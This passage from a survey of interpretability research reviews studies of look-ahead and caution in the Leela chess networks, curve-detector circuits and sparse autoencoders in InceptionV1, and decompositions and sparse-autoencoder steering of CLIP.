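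The case is strong because patching, the attention heads and the probe all point to the same squares, but it applies to a narrow set of positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. In the remaining 17% of the selected puzzles, the effects were generally much weaker, and the special weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined. Jenner and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof, and it doesn't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play.

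### Longer and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move is the player's fourth, after three replies by the opponent. Probes still predicted its landing square better than probes on a random network, but with low accuracy. Cruz thinks the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

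Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In a "112" puzzle, such as the one with the knight, the first two moves land on the same square and the third on a different one, while in a "123" puzzle all three squares are different. L12H12 was important in 112 puzzles but much less so in 123 puzzles, where no single head had a strong effect. It also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active in longer lines that did not. In longer puzzles, L12H12 seemed to respond to the same patterns of squares whether they occurred early or late in the line. This suggests that the network can reuse the same mechanism at different depths, but only for certain kinds of tactics. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

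Jenner and colleagues examined only one line at a time. To test whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela chose about half the time. Patching the landing square of the *third* move in one line often made the *first* move of the other line more likely. The network therefore seems to process later moves in both lines, but this doesn't show that it compares them. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 100%, so anything that weakens one line will strengthen the other, even if the network evaluates each independently.

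Lin, Jin and colleagues give the best evidence on this point in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). They studied BT4, a newer Leela network, and trained sparse replacements for its layers, using transcoders and a similar method for attention heads. For each position, they switched off features one at a time to find the 100 that most influenced each of BT4's top two moves.

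On average, the two sets shared only 7.05% of all the features in either set, so two sets of 100 features would share about 13. The overlap fell to 1.63% when Leela strongly preferred one move and rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Features in one set also affected each other much more than they affected features in the other set. Leela apparently works on its candidate moves in parallel and mostly separately, and they compete most clearly in the final step, which turns scores into probabilities. This is still incomplete evidence of search as Taufeeque and colleagues defined it for Sokoban, which requires choosing the plan with the highest predicted value.

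### When the network finds the right move and plays another

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) showed in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that Leela often fails to play a winning move even when its look-ahead finds one. They used the logit lens, which converts the activations of an intermediate layer into move probabilities as if the later layers had added nothing. In many puzzles, which they called "forgotten puzzles", an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not.

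They applied Jenner and colleagues' filters to collect 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. To make sure Leela could follow the winning line, they also required it to assign a probability above 50% to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and Leela preferred a quiet move in 68.3%. Almost half of the lines ended in checkmate.

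An intermediate layer might have found the right move by luck, so the team repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests. The third move's landing square was again unusually important. Cutting the special weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. The probe could predict the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The look-ahead was therefore mostly intact, and something else must have overridden its result. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the last attention step, so much of the override happens in the small part of the network after that step.

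Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. For a concept *c*, such as the safety of one's own king, they measured how much a layer's move probabilities would change it on average:

Δ*c* = Σ π(*m*) × [*c*(after *m*) − *c*(before *m*)]

Here π(*m*) is the probability of move *m*, and the sum covers all legal moves. For example, if a layer gives 75% probability to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 25% to one that reduces it by 40, Δ*c* is 15 − 10 = 5. Earlier layers favoured moves that attack the opponent's king, while later ones increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king.

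To test whether this preference causes the override, the team used ordinary positions to calculate a steering vector that reduces the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats. When they added it to the second-to-last layer, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, although Leela failed 129 puzzles that it had solved before. Random vectors helped much less.

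This is good evidence that caution contributes to the problem, but the steering did not affect only that problem. With steering, Leela also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so some of the benefit must come from bolder play in positions that reward it. The team used Stockfish's concepts as approximations and did not identify the mechanism behind the preference.

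Lin and colleagues found what may be a related failure in BT4. In one position, White can checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network slightly prefers another capture. Removing White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, makes the network choose the right move. Switching off the feature that detects the g2 pawn, while leaving the pawn on the board, has the same effect.

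| Move | Original position | Without the g2 pawn | With the pawn feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7 (checkmate) | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

Lin and colleagues traced the effect through features for queen exchanges and threats to White's king, and concluded that the network gave too much weight to defence. The analysis covers a single position, but they reached a similar diagnosis with a different method on a different network.

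Training on the forgotten puzzles would have taught Leela's network the winning move in nearly every case. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the search that produces the training data on each puzzle, and the search's most visited move was the winning one in 99.4% of cases. The network's preference for safety probably helps in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it doesn't. With enough search, the full engine recovers the winning moves.

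This limits what researchers can conclude from finding an algorithm in a network. Someone who predicted Leela's moves from a perfect understanding of its look-ahead alone would be wrong about every forgotten puzzle. They would also need to know what else influences the output and which influence prevails. The maze study had the same gap, since it didn't find what weighs the cheese against the corner. A wrong move also doesn't prove that the network failed to find the right one.

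### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues could find only concepts that people had already defined. In *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people might not know. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line from the same position. They looked for a direction in the network's activations that separated the two, and treated each direction they found as a candidate concept.

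To test whether the candidate concepts could be taught, the team trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and checked whether it learned more than it did from random positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. A novelty test, which compared the concepts with positions from human games, removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

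Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in such puzzles, and solved new ones. All four improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points, but each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles. If the three phases were equal in size, each had 12 to 16 puzzles, and a gain of 6 points is one extra correct answer. The comparison with random positions applied only to the AI student. Without a similar comparison group of grandmasters, it is hard to tell whether they improved because they learned the concepts, got used to the puzzles, or received slightly easier ones at the end. The study shows that a network's activations can provide teaching material for experts, but it is weak evidence of how much the grandmasters learned.

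### What remains of the four problems

Problem 8.4 is to work out how a chess network computes any one feature, and researchers have now explained several parts of the process. In the missed checkmate, Lin and colleagues found three attention features that carry information about White's bishop from d3 to h7, where it protects the queen. But nobody has a step-by-step account of how Leela generates a future move, computes the reply and evaluates the line. Researchers have a far more complete account of the Sokoban network, where they traced how particular weights extend a path and cancel it at a wall.

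New networks may make this easier. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe the transformer design behind recent versions of Leela. They trained a sparse replacement on a related model that predicts human moves, and found many features for tactics such as forks and pins, which they could locate on particular squares. They call these results preliminary and say that deeper analysis is needed to understand how the network plans. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that more computation moves to later layers when a network with fixed weights is set to play at a higher level. The paper compares this to human players, who plan further ahead as they improve. But the result doesn't show that the network looks further ahead, because later layers don't necessarily represent later moves.

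There is much less work on other games. For problem 8.2, Haoxing Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied how the Go network Leela Zero evaluates ladders, and traced the evaluation to a few components. A ladder can run across the whole board, and a distant stone in its path can change the result. The network might compute the chase move by move, or it might simply detect a stone on the relevant diagonal. Distinguishing these would require tests like those of Jenner and colleagues, and no one seems to have published them for a Go network.

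Problem 8.3, to train and study a miniature AlphaZero, also remains open. The closest work is *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, in which Lovering, Forde and colleagues used probes and behavioural tests to study concepts in a version of AlphaZero that plays the board game Hex. It dates from about the same time as McGrath and colleagues' study, before Nanda wrote his list.

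## What became of the circuits found in image classifiers?

Taufeeque and colleagues' weight-by-weight explanation of the Sokoban network resembles earlier work on the image classifier InceptionV1. Between 2017 and 2021, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and their colleagues worked out what many of InceptionV1's neurons respond to and how some of them connect. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage of the early layers. Nanda invited others to continue this work in problems 7.4 to 7.9 of his list.

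### Making pictures of what a neuron responds to

A weight means little until a researcher knows what the neurons at both ends of it respond to. One way to find out is feature visualisation, which Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert described in *Feature Visualization* (2017). Starting from an image of random noise, *x*, each step moves the pixels in the direction that increases the neuron's activation, *a*(*x*):

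*x* ← *x* + η ∇*a*(*x*)

Here ∇*a* lists how much a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose brightening one pixel by one unit would raise the activation by 0.2, and brightening another by one unit would lower it by 0.1. With η = 10, the step brightens the first pixel by 2 units and darkens the second by 1.

Without constraints, this procedure mostly produces fine, meaningless patterns that happen to activate the neuron strongly. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels suppresses these patterns but also weakens real edges. Researchers can instead shift, rotate or resize the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes build up. They can also restrict the search to images that a second network rates as realistic. This gives the most lifelike pictures, but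 makes it unclear how much of a picture comes from the neuron and how much from the second network.

A single generated image can also be misleading. For one neuron, the method produced something like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The team then generated several images at once, optimising them to differ from each other as well as to activate the neuron. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responds mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the neuron broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

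### Ten neurons that detect curves

The team's most thorough study examined ten neurons in the network's fifth layer, mixed3b. (Nanda's post implies there are eight.) In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that each neuron responds most strongly to curves at one angle, and less as the curve turns away from it. When they rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron's response weakened as the next neuron's grew. Simple drawings of curves could raise a neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference.

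These tests show that curves activate the neurons, but other things might activate them too. To check for this, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by eye without knowing how strongly each one activated neuron 379. The strongest activations reliably came from curves. Weak activations were far more common and harder to judge. Images of curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output, weighted by activation strength. The team attributed the rest to noisy images and labelling mistakes, since closer analysis revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had marked as having none. That explanation is plausible, but the 55% figure alone would not rule out a second function.

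The neurons were also sensitive to barely visible changes in a drawn curve, which could move their activation by several standard deviations. The team had expected to understand the curve detectors in a week but spent months on them.

### How lines become a curve

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), by Olah and colleagues, sorts the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families. The first layer consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to a small edge at a particular angle. Neurons in the second layer combine several Gabor filters, so they respond to an edge whichever side is dark. The third layer builds on these to detect longer lines and tiny curves, and the next two layers detect larger curves. The team was confident about only some of the families, since many were just convenient groupings and it had studied some neurons for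 only a few minutes.

The grid below is an invented example of how a neuron could detect an arch using detectors for rising, level and falling lines. Each cell shows which line detector the neuron uses at that position and the weight it gives that detector.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Upper row** | 0 | rising, +1 | level, +1 | falling, +1 | 0 |
| **Lower row** | rising, +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | falling, +1 |

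The neuron adds up the weights of the line detectors that are active in the right places, subtracts 3, and outputs zero if the result is negative.

| Picture | Sum of weights | After subtracting 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete arch | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Arch with one end missing | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight line rising from lower 1 to upper 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Level line along the upper row | 1 | −2 | 0 |
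| Arch upside down | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The real detectors use larger grids with many different weights, and they draw on smaller curve detectors as well as lines.

Rotating the whole grid, along with the angles of its lines, gives a detector for an arch lying on its side. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in InceptionV1, where the weights of one curve detector are approximately a rotated copy of another's, although nothing in the network's design requires this. They called such families of neurons equivariant, meaning that a change to the input, such as a rotation, has the same effect as swapping one neuron for another.

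Nanda's post *200 COP in MI* puts the curve circuit at about 50,000 parameters. To test their understanding of it, Olah's team wrote a short Python program that set the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers without copying the learned values. Nanda wrote that these artificial neurons "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. *Curve Circuits* compared them with the learned neurons on drawn curves, which are an easier test than photographs. The artificial neurons were worse than the learned ones at handling colour and texture, a weakness already known when problem 7.4 was posed.

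The team could also predict the effect of an edit. When they removed a neuron that detects a head and neck facing right, the network misclassified animals facing right. Few later studies of image classifiers have both explained the weights in readable terms and tested the explanation by predicting what an edit would do.

### The missing curve detectors

The ten curve detectors do not cover all angles equally well. Cammarata and colleagues plotted the detectors' responses on a circle and saw two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. "Double curve" neurons in the same layer partly explain the gaps, because they respond to curves at two very different angles and help fill them. These neurons looked polysemantic, and in 2020 the team had no good way to separate their meanings.

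Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to the problem with sparse autoencoders. The idea is to describe a layer's activations as a sum of a few feature directions:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is the direction for feature *i*, *f*ᵢ is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. Suppose *b* is zero, curve A activates neurons 1 and 2 equally, and curve B activates neurons 1 and 3. Neuron 1 alone can't distinguish the curves. But the activations (2, 2, 0) are twice curve A's direction, (1, 1, 0), so the autoencoder can mark curve A as present and curve B as absent.

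Gorton trained autoencoders on each of the first five layers, with dictionaries two to eight times as large as the set of neurons they described. Gorton took the training data from ten positions in each image, sampling more active positions more often because most positions, such as those on plain backgrounds, produce little activity.

In mixed3b, some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at angles in several of the gaps (Gorton plots these angles but doesn't list them in degrees). The network had therefore represented those angles using combinations of neurons that nobody would have recognised individually as curve detectors.

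The autoencoders also split several mixed neurons:

| Neuron | Response of the whole neuron | Features found by the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 359 in mixed3b | Curves at two very different angles | Two single-curve detectors and a double-curve detector |
| 376 in mixed3b | Boundaries, preferably with fur on one side | A general boundary detector and a fur-boundary detector at the same angle |
| 44 in the second layer | No clear category | Brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex edge patterns |

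The double-curve detector left over from neuron 359 might be a feature the network uses, or the autoencoder might have failed to finish the split. Gorton therefore trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. The double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features strengthened, which favours the second explanation.

This partly answers problem 7.8, on what polysemantic neurons are doing. Gorton called the paper a very early report and presented selected examples, judged mainly from images that activate each feature. The paper does not test whether changing a feature changes the classification. The neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts is also in a later layer than any the paper covers.

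InceptionV1 splits each of its later layers into parallel branches with filters of different sizes. To save computing power, Gorton examined only one branch in each of two layers, expecting most features to stay within a branch. Later experiments on the whole mixed3b layer showed that even the most concentrated features had only about 80% of their positive weight on the branch she had studied, and many were spread widely. The curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the main result still holds, but the original autoencoders would have missed features that depend on several branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) studied how features are distributed across branches and concluded that understanding the whole network would need automated methods.

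*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) challenges the idea of counting curve detectors. It uses dictionaries whose entries are blocks of several dimensions, and a single block captures curves at every angle. For example, the network could store a curve's angle θ as two numbers, (cos θ, sin θ). A curve at 0° would be (1, 0), one at 90° would be (0, 1), and one at 45° would be about (0.71, 0.71). Every angle would have its own point on a circle, with no gaps. Each neuron or ordinary autoencoder feature covers a slice of that circle, and the number of slices depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

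The same block helps explain some unusual curve neurons that respond the same way when a curve is rotated by 180°. These neurons draw on a second component that repeats every 180°, as cos 2θ does. On this account, Gorton's features were good evidence that the network represents the missing angles, but "missing detectors" is a misleading name for them because the network represents angle continuously and the ten neurons sample it unevenly.

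### Searching for families of features

Problem 7.7 is to find equivariant families in the late layers, where the relationship between neurons might be conceptual. The original team had already seen hints of this in the middle layers, where rotated copies become less common and mirror-image pairs more common. Those layers also contain dog-head detectors for short and long snouts, and matching features for people and dogs. Researchers had found these by looking through neurons by hand.

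In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), Gorton automated the search. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several related sets of activations at once. Gorton's crosscoder takes the activations for one image and predicts the activations for 32 versions of it, made from 16 rotations with and without a mirror flip. Each feature's dictionary entry therefore has 32 blocks, one for each version.

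To rotate a feature, one just moves its blocks around. Gorton measured how closely two features were related by trying every such rearrangement *g* and keeping the best match:

*S*ᵢⱼ = max over *g* of cos(*f*ᵢ, *g*(*f*ⱼ))

The cosine is 1 if two entries point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In a simpler case with four rotations and a single number per block, the entries (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) have a cosine of 0, so an ordinary comparison would treat them as unrelated. Shifting the second entry by one place makes it identical to the first, so *S* is 1 and the method assigns them to the same family.

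On a map of these similarities, the features in mixed3b formed clusters that largely matched the families Olah's team had proposed. One cluster ran gradually from sharp corners to rounded dents. Comparing the blocks within one entry also shows a feature's symmetry. A curve detector matches itself only after a full turn, while a line detector also matches itself after half a turn.

Gorton found that the clusters were clearer than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Some of that improvement comes from how the two maps measured similarity, since the crosscoder's measure counts rotated copies as identical and the ordinary autoencoder's does not. The agreement with the earlier families is more informative, because the crosscoder did not receive those families as labels.

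None of this answers problem 7.7, because mixed3b is an early layer. Gorton describes the features in a late layer, mixed5b, as cleaner, which is encouraging. But the method requires transforming the input, and turning a picture of a dog into an otherwise identical picture of a person is much harder than rotating a photograph by 22.5 degrees. Gorton suggests trying changes of size or hue, but both are still geometric or visual. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) considers size in a ResNet, the architecture in problem 7.1.

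### Are newer networks easier to interpret?

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, so its neurons might have been unusually hard or unusually easy to understand. There was some reason to hope larger networks would be clearer, since with more neurons there is less need for any one of them to have several meanings. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this with human participants in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023).

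They compared nine networks, ranging in size from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. They also compared networks trained on about a million images with similarly designed networks trained on 400 million.

Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit (a channel, in a convolutional network) and nine that activate it very little, then chose which of two new photographs activates it more. The examples were either photographs or pictures made by feature visualisation. For each network, the team recruited at least 63 people who passed its attention checks. Each made 40 choices, so 30 people judged each of 84 randomly selected units. The published data contain more than 130,000 answers about 767 units.

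With photographs as examples, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks, compared with 50% for guessing. If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it in about 60% of cases and guessed correctly in half of the rest. The networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85%, but most differences in participants' scores between networks were not statistically significant. Neither larger networks nor more training data improved the scores, and participants did slightly worse on the ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than on GoogLeNet.

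Feature visualisations were less helpful than photographs for every network, although training a ResNet to resist deliberately misleading changes to its input made its visualisations much more useful. The 2022 list recommends feature visualisation as the first step for ResNets (7.1) and diffusion models (7.16). These results suggest that someone starting on either problem should also look at ordinary examples.

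The 80% figure makes the units look more understandable than they are. The two test photographs were those that activated the unit most and least, and scores fell sharply when the team chose less extreme pairs. A person may therefore recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly without being able to predict its usual behaviour. Cammarata had the same difficulty with the weak activations of neuron 379.

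Some of the differences between architectures may also reflect where the units were in each network. GoogLeNet's units came only from the ends of its main blocks, the vision transformers' units came from one type of layer, and the other networks' units came from a wider range.

Individual units may not be the right thing to test. Gorton's work the following year showed that features in InceptionV1 can be spread over several neurons, so a large network might have clearer features than GoogLeNet even if its units are just as mixed. Repeating Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment on autoencoder features from networks of different sizes would test this. Their existing study is good evidence against the hope that individual units would become clear as networks grew, but it doesn't show that large networks are harder to understand by other means.

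### Finding circuits automatically

If explaining ten neurons takes months, nobody will explain a whole network by hand. Several groups have therefore tried to find circuits automatically, usually by removing as much of the network as they can. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022), which appeared about six months before Nanda's list, describes a method that estimates how much each part of the network matters to a chosen feature and deletes the least important parts. This is meant to leave a sparse path that produces nearly the same activation as the full network.

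Andrade (2025) used pruning to find circuits for whole categories. Removing many connections shifts the general level of activation, so Andrade also adjusted the bias of each circuit's output unit. On new images, the circuits averaged 47.5% accuracy, compared with 52.3% for the complete network. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* found that the overlap between circuits for different categories ranged from less than 1% to more than 99%.

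A circuit that works on a sample of images may fail on others. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses this with a verifier, a program that can prove statements about every input within a defined range. The method finds circuits of individual neurons in networks that classify handwritten digits, and circuits of whole filters in networks for tasks such as recognising traffic signs. These are standard test networks for verifiers, and the method's guarantees have not been extended to InceptionV1. *EXP-CAM* (2025) instead finds circuits by matching a classifier's activations.

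This work partly addresses problem 7.9, and it is more systematic than browsing the weights by eye. Andrade's result shows that a small part of the network is nearly enough to recognise a category, but to explain how the pruned network does this, someone would still have to work out what its neurons represent and why their connections have the weights they do. Olah's team had done that for the curve circuit, which is why they could write it again from scratch.

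### Patching, scrubbing and training

Nobody seems to have published a test of activation patching on InceptionV1 (7.15), though researchers have used related methods on other image networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) demonstrates one on a six-layer convolutional network that compresses and reconstructs small pictures. The method estimates how much worse the reconstruction would be if each layer's contribution were zero, and keeps the three layers with the largest effects as the circuit. Using zeros avoids the need for two photographs that differ in only one object. But three of six layers is a very coarse circuit, and zero may be an unnatural input for the rest of the network.

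*Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes another way around the lack of matched photographs. In a method called causal attribution via activation patching, researchers take the activations associated with one patch of an image and insert them into the model's run on a neutral image. The change in the output is an estimate of how much that patch matters. Some form of patching would therefore probably work on InceptionV1, although its convolutional layers mix neighbouring parts of the picture, which would make it harder to assign activations to a single object.

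Causal scrubbing (7.6) would test the curve circuit more strictly than the handmade copy does. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many small weights in the detectors. The copy shows that a network can detect curves without those weights, but the original might still rely on them. Scrubbing would test this by replacing the activations that pass through those weights with activations from other images and measuring how much the curve detectors' responses change. Neither of Gorton's two papers includes this test.

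Problem 7.14 is whether the curve detectors form suddenly during training. In his 2020 talk, Olah had already listed the development of features and circuits during training as an open question. Cammarata's and Gorton's experiments all used the finished network, so they can't show whether the change was sudden or gradual. Gorton's results and *Structuring Sparsity* would also affect how to measure this. A single neuron might abruptly become a clear curve detector while the layer's representation of angle improves steadily across many neurons, so a study that tracked only the ten known neurons could wrongly suggest that the whole layer changed suddenly.

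## Which language-model methods carried over to image and robot models?

Gorton applied sparse autoencoders, a method from language-model research, to InceptionV1. Researchers have applied other language-model methods mostly to newer image models. Many of these models are transformers, so researchers could reuse much of what they had developed for text. The results are relevant to problems 7.2 (vision transformers), 7.10 to 7.13 (CLIP) and 7.16 to 7.18 (image generators). Researchers have also applied similar methods to robot models.

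### How a transformer reads an image

A language model receives text as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vision transformer makes a similar list by cutting an image into squares called patches. One common version of CLIP cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into a seven-by-seven grid of patches. The network multiplies each patch's pixel values by learned weights to get a vector, then adds another vector that marks the patch's position. It also adds a class token to the list, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image and gathers information about the whole.

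From here on, the network works much like a language model. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total for each token, and CLIP computes its output from the class token's final total. Researchers can therefore ask how much each head added to that total, as they do with language models.

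Internal vectors are harder to translate into text in image models than in language models. A language model outputs tokens from a known vocabulary, which researchers can use to translate its vectors. Image patches have no such vocabulary, but OpenAI trained CLIP to place pictures and their captions close together in one shared space, so researchers can use captions instead.

### Labelling attention heads with captions

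Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, wrote CLIP's description of an image as a sum of vectors in that shared space:

*image vector* = *initial class token* + Σ *attention heads* + Σ *MLPs*

Apart from a rescaling, CLIP scores a caption by taking the dot product of the caption's vector with the image vector. Each head adds a contribution to the image vector, so each has its own share of the score. Suppose the image vector is (2, 4), the sum of (2, 1) from one head and (0, 3) from another. If the caption's vector is (0, 1), the heads' shares are 1 and 3, which add up to 4, the dot product for the whole image vector.

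To find out which terms matter, the team replaced them with their averages over many images, which removes anything specific to one image. In the ViT-L version, doing this for all the MLPs lowered accuracy on ImageNet photographs only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing the early attention layers' terms also made little difference. Nearly all the direct contributions came from the last four attention layers, which together have 64 heads.

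The team then collected 3,498 short descriptions written by ChatGPT to use as possible labels. For each head, an algorithm picks the description along which the head's contributions vary most from image to image. It then subtracts that component and repeats the search on what remains. With 60 descriptions for each head and all other terms replaced by their averages, CLIP still classified 72.77% of the photographs correctly.

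Many of the heads have a recognisable subject. One head's top descriptions are places such as Seoul and Cyprus, and others specialise in colours, shapes or the number of objects. Researchers can also split the sum by patch to check the labels. When a head's main description for a picture was "Photo taken in Paris, France", the patches showing the Eiffel Tower were responsible.

The labels also helped to correct a known fault, which is that models often judge a bird by its background. The Waterbirds test set shows land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. Gandelsman and colleagues averaged out the heads they had labelled as relating to location, and compared this with the best of five attempts at averaging out ten random heads. The table gives the accuracy for whichever combination of bird and background the model handled worst.

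| CLIP version | Unchanged | Ten random heads removed | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

The labels are clearly informative, but the result usually cited, a 25-point gain for ViT-L, is not typical. Ten of those points could be gained without knowing anything about the heads, although it took five attempts. On ViT-H, the largest model, using the labels added only about six points and left it below the unchanged ViT-B.

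This is a substantial answer to problem 7.12, on CLIP's attention heads, but it has two important limits. First, the sum covers only direct contributions, and an MLP that adds little to the output directly may still supply the information that a late head passes on. Second, some heads have no clear subject. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that these heads may work only in combination, or that the pool lacked the right description. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that CLIP has few heads and many concepts, so each head has to carry several. That paper divides the sum further, into contributions from pairs of a neuron and a head.

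The method also needs some adapting for other networks. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) extends it to other vision transformers, some of which restrict attention to a window or grid of patches, so the simple sum does not apply directly.

Work on the remaining CLIP problems is less complete. Nanda's problem 7.13 is to find a better way to generate the text that most activates a neuron, and choosing from a fixed pool of descriptions only partly solves it. Problem 7.10 is to find which earlier neurons a CLIP neuron is built from. Gandelsman's group later studied individual neurons, but traced their influence forwards, through later attention heads to the output.

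### Sparse autoencoders on CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prisma* that progress on image models has been slow partly because researchers lacked ready-made tools. Their open-source toolkit of the same name gives researchers access to the activations of more than 75 image and video transformers. Its commands follow those of TransformerLens, Nanda's library for language models. They also released more than 80 trained sparse autoencoders, as well as toy vision transformers with one to four layers for people with little computing power.

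The autoencoders used unexpectedly many active features on CLIP, about 500 per patch from a dictionary of 49,152. Good autoencoders of similar accuracy for the language model GPT-2 Small use between 12 and 74 per token. When the team limited the number on CLIP to 64 or 128, many features still had several unrelated meanings.

One possible reason is that a picture contains more information than a sentence. Another is that CLIP divides its input into larger pieces. It uses about 50 patches, while GPT-2 can divide its input into 1,024 tokens, about twenty times as many. Dividing 500 features per patch by 20 gives 25, which is within the normal range for language. This argument is only suggestive, but it could be tested by checking whether CLIP models with smaller patches need fewer features for each patch. Joseph and colleagues also point out that the class token behaves differently from the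 patches, and that the training recipes came from language models and may not suit images.

In some layers, CLIP's performance improved when the team replaced its activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction. The autoencoder may have removed noise, but the team did not establish the cause. The result is useful for building a better classifier but awkward for interpretability, because a reconstruction that outperforms the original activations has left out something that affected the model's behaviour.

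In a companion study, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how precisely each feature can control the output. They set a feature to a high value on every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Their score adds up the squares of these changes. If a feature moves all the probability onto *n* words equally, the score is about

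*n* × (1/*n*)² = 1/*n*

A feature that shifts CLIP's output toward only one word, such as "dragon", scores close to 1, and one that spreads its effect over ten words scores about 0.1. The team counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.1. In the last layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features they tested were steerable, and about 100 had nearly perfect scores. Typically, 10–15% of features in the deeper layers were steerable.

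Individual neurons were steerable about as often as the autoencoder's features, but there are far fewer of them. In a sample of a quarter of each, the features could reach about 550 of the 5,000 words and the neurons about 50. The features reached more words mostly because the autoencoder has 64 times as many of them as the layer has dimensions. On average, each sampled neuron reached more words than each sampled feature. The study gives no comparable score for a language model, so it can't show whether CLIP is harder or easier to steer than one.

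The team also tested whether switching features off could make CLIP more reliable. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%, or to 36.6% when they accepted some loss of accuracy on other groups. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Gandelsman's team, whose CLIP models all divided pictures into smaller patches. They had more success against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word such as "tiger" on a picture of something else. They switched off 495 features that were more active when a picture contained added text, and compared the result with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that changes only CLIP's text input.

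| Defence | RTA-100 test | PAINT test | Materzyńska test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Features switched off | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

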